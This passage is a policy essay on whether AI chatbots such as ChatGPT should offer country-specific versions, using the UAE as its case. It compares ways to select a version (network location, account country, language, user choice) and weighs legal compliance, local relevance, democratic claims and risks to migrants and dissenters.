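### What could select the version

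A company that offered national versions to the public would need a way to decide who gets which version. OpenAI's policy doesn't cover this. The options below assume that the UAE has its own version and every other country gets the global one.

| What selects the version | A British tourist in Dubai for a week | An Emirati woman returning after ten years in Canada | Liza's sister in Manila, asking about Liza's contract |
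|---|---|---|---|
| Network location | UAE version, perhaps only on hotel wi-fi | UAE version from the first day | Global version |
| Account country | Global version | Global version until she updates her account | Global version |
| Language | Global version if he writes in English | UAE version in Arabic, global version in English | Global version |
| User's choice | Either | Either | Either |

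Network location is the country from which a device seems to connect. It is a reasonable guide to which state can require the company to withhold something, and the company can use it without knowing where anyone comes from. But when people are abroad, their mobile data often travels through their home network. The tourist might get the global version in the street, using his British SIM card, and the UAE version on the hotel Wi-Fi. A VPN, a service that routes a connection through another country, can also make a device seem to be somewhere it isn't.

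As in Oslo, location is a much worse guide to customs than to law. Most residents of the UAE are not citizens, so a default based on citizens' customs would assume the customs of a community other than their own, though some of these residents would share many of them.

The account country is more stable, which helps tourists but not people who move permanently. Liza may have opened her account in Manila and not thought about it since. An account setting only records where someone once said they lived, while European courts look for a person's habitual residence.

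A user's language is a poor guide to which national version of a chatbot they should get. More than twenty countries have Arabic as an official language, so a Sudanese accountant in Khartoum could get the version built around Emirati customs because he writes in Arabic. The returning Emirati might get one version when she writes to her mother and another when she works on her CV, if she uses a different language for each.

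Letting users choose a version respects their own view of where they belong, and it suits people who need different norms on different days. But their choice can't determine which legal restrictions apply, since a ban has little effect if anyone can switch it off. The choice also leaves a record, which could endanger a resident of a country that punishes dissent if it shows that she rejected the national version.

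Most of these difficulties arise because a national version ties language, legal restrictions, legal information and customs to a single country. The language of a reply can instead follow the language of the message, and legal restrictions can follow the user's location, with a notice. The law that the chatbot explains should depend on the question. Liza's sister, for example, needs to know about Emirati employment law, although she has never left the Philippines. Which customs apply depends on the people involved and what the user wants. A company that handled these separately would need few full national versions, but it would need good information about each country, available to anyone who asks.

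### Should a country have its own version?

Relevance is a good reason for some localisation. Models that answer legal questions with American rules fail people in Abu Dhabi whatever their nationality, and a tourist needs the local emergency number as much as a citizen does. But this argument supports better information about the UAE, which the global version could also provide, not a default set of Emirati values.

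Companies also have to obey the law where they operate. If OpenAI refused to withhold anything, a government could block ChatGPT, and Liza would lose access to it. She might be left with a domestic chatbot whose makers have not promised to reveal what they omit. This is a realistic alternative, because the UAE has tried for years to develop models that reflect its own culture, as Albergotti notes. A restriction the chatbot discloses is better than one it hides, provided the notice is specific enough to be useful.

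There is also a democratic argument for national versions. At present, a few companies in the United States and China set most chatbots' defaults. Estonia's parliament has a better claim than any of them to decide what Estonian schools teach, because voters can replace its members. In the UAE this argument is weak even for citizens, who elect only half of a national council that advises the government. It is weak almost everywhere for migrants, who are usually the residents a national default fits worst, because most countries don't let them vote in national elections.

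Minorities and dissenters have more to fear from a national version than from a foreign one with odd assumptions. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request breaks the law. That message could be a useful warning for a gay resident who has just arrived, but it could also frighten her out of asking anything else, including where to find a safe doctor. The Model Spec bars the model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", so ChatGPT shouldn't report her to the police on its own initiative, but that rule doesn't prevent a state from demanding her chats.

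Commercial pressure could also weaken the limits OpenAI has set. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that the company signed the November agreements while seeking money from investors in the region. A company that needs a government's goodwill is in a poor position to refuse when that government asks for a change of emphasis, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI traded away its rules. Changes of emphasis are also hard to detect, because no single reply has to contain a falsehood or a legally required omission.

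Residents who dislike a restricted version may be able to avoid it. Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because some open models are now small enough to run on a phone. These models help people who know they exist and can judge their answers. The tourist is unlikely to look for one, since he has no reason to think that his usual chatbot has changed. A short notice at the start of a conversation would help him more than a choice buried in the settings.

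The case for national versions is therefore good for language, legal compliance and local facts, much weaker for customs, and weakest for politics. A chatbot that explained Emirati employment law accurately in Tagalog would help Liza, but it would serve her badly if it also defended that law whenever she asked whether it was fair.
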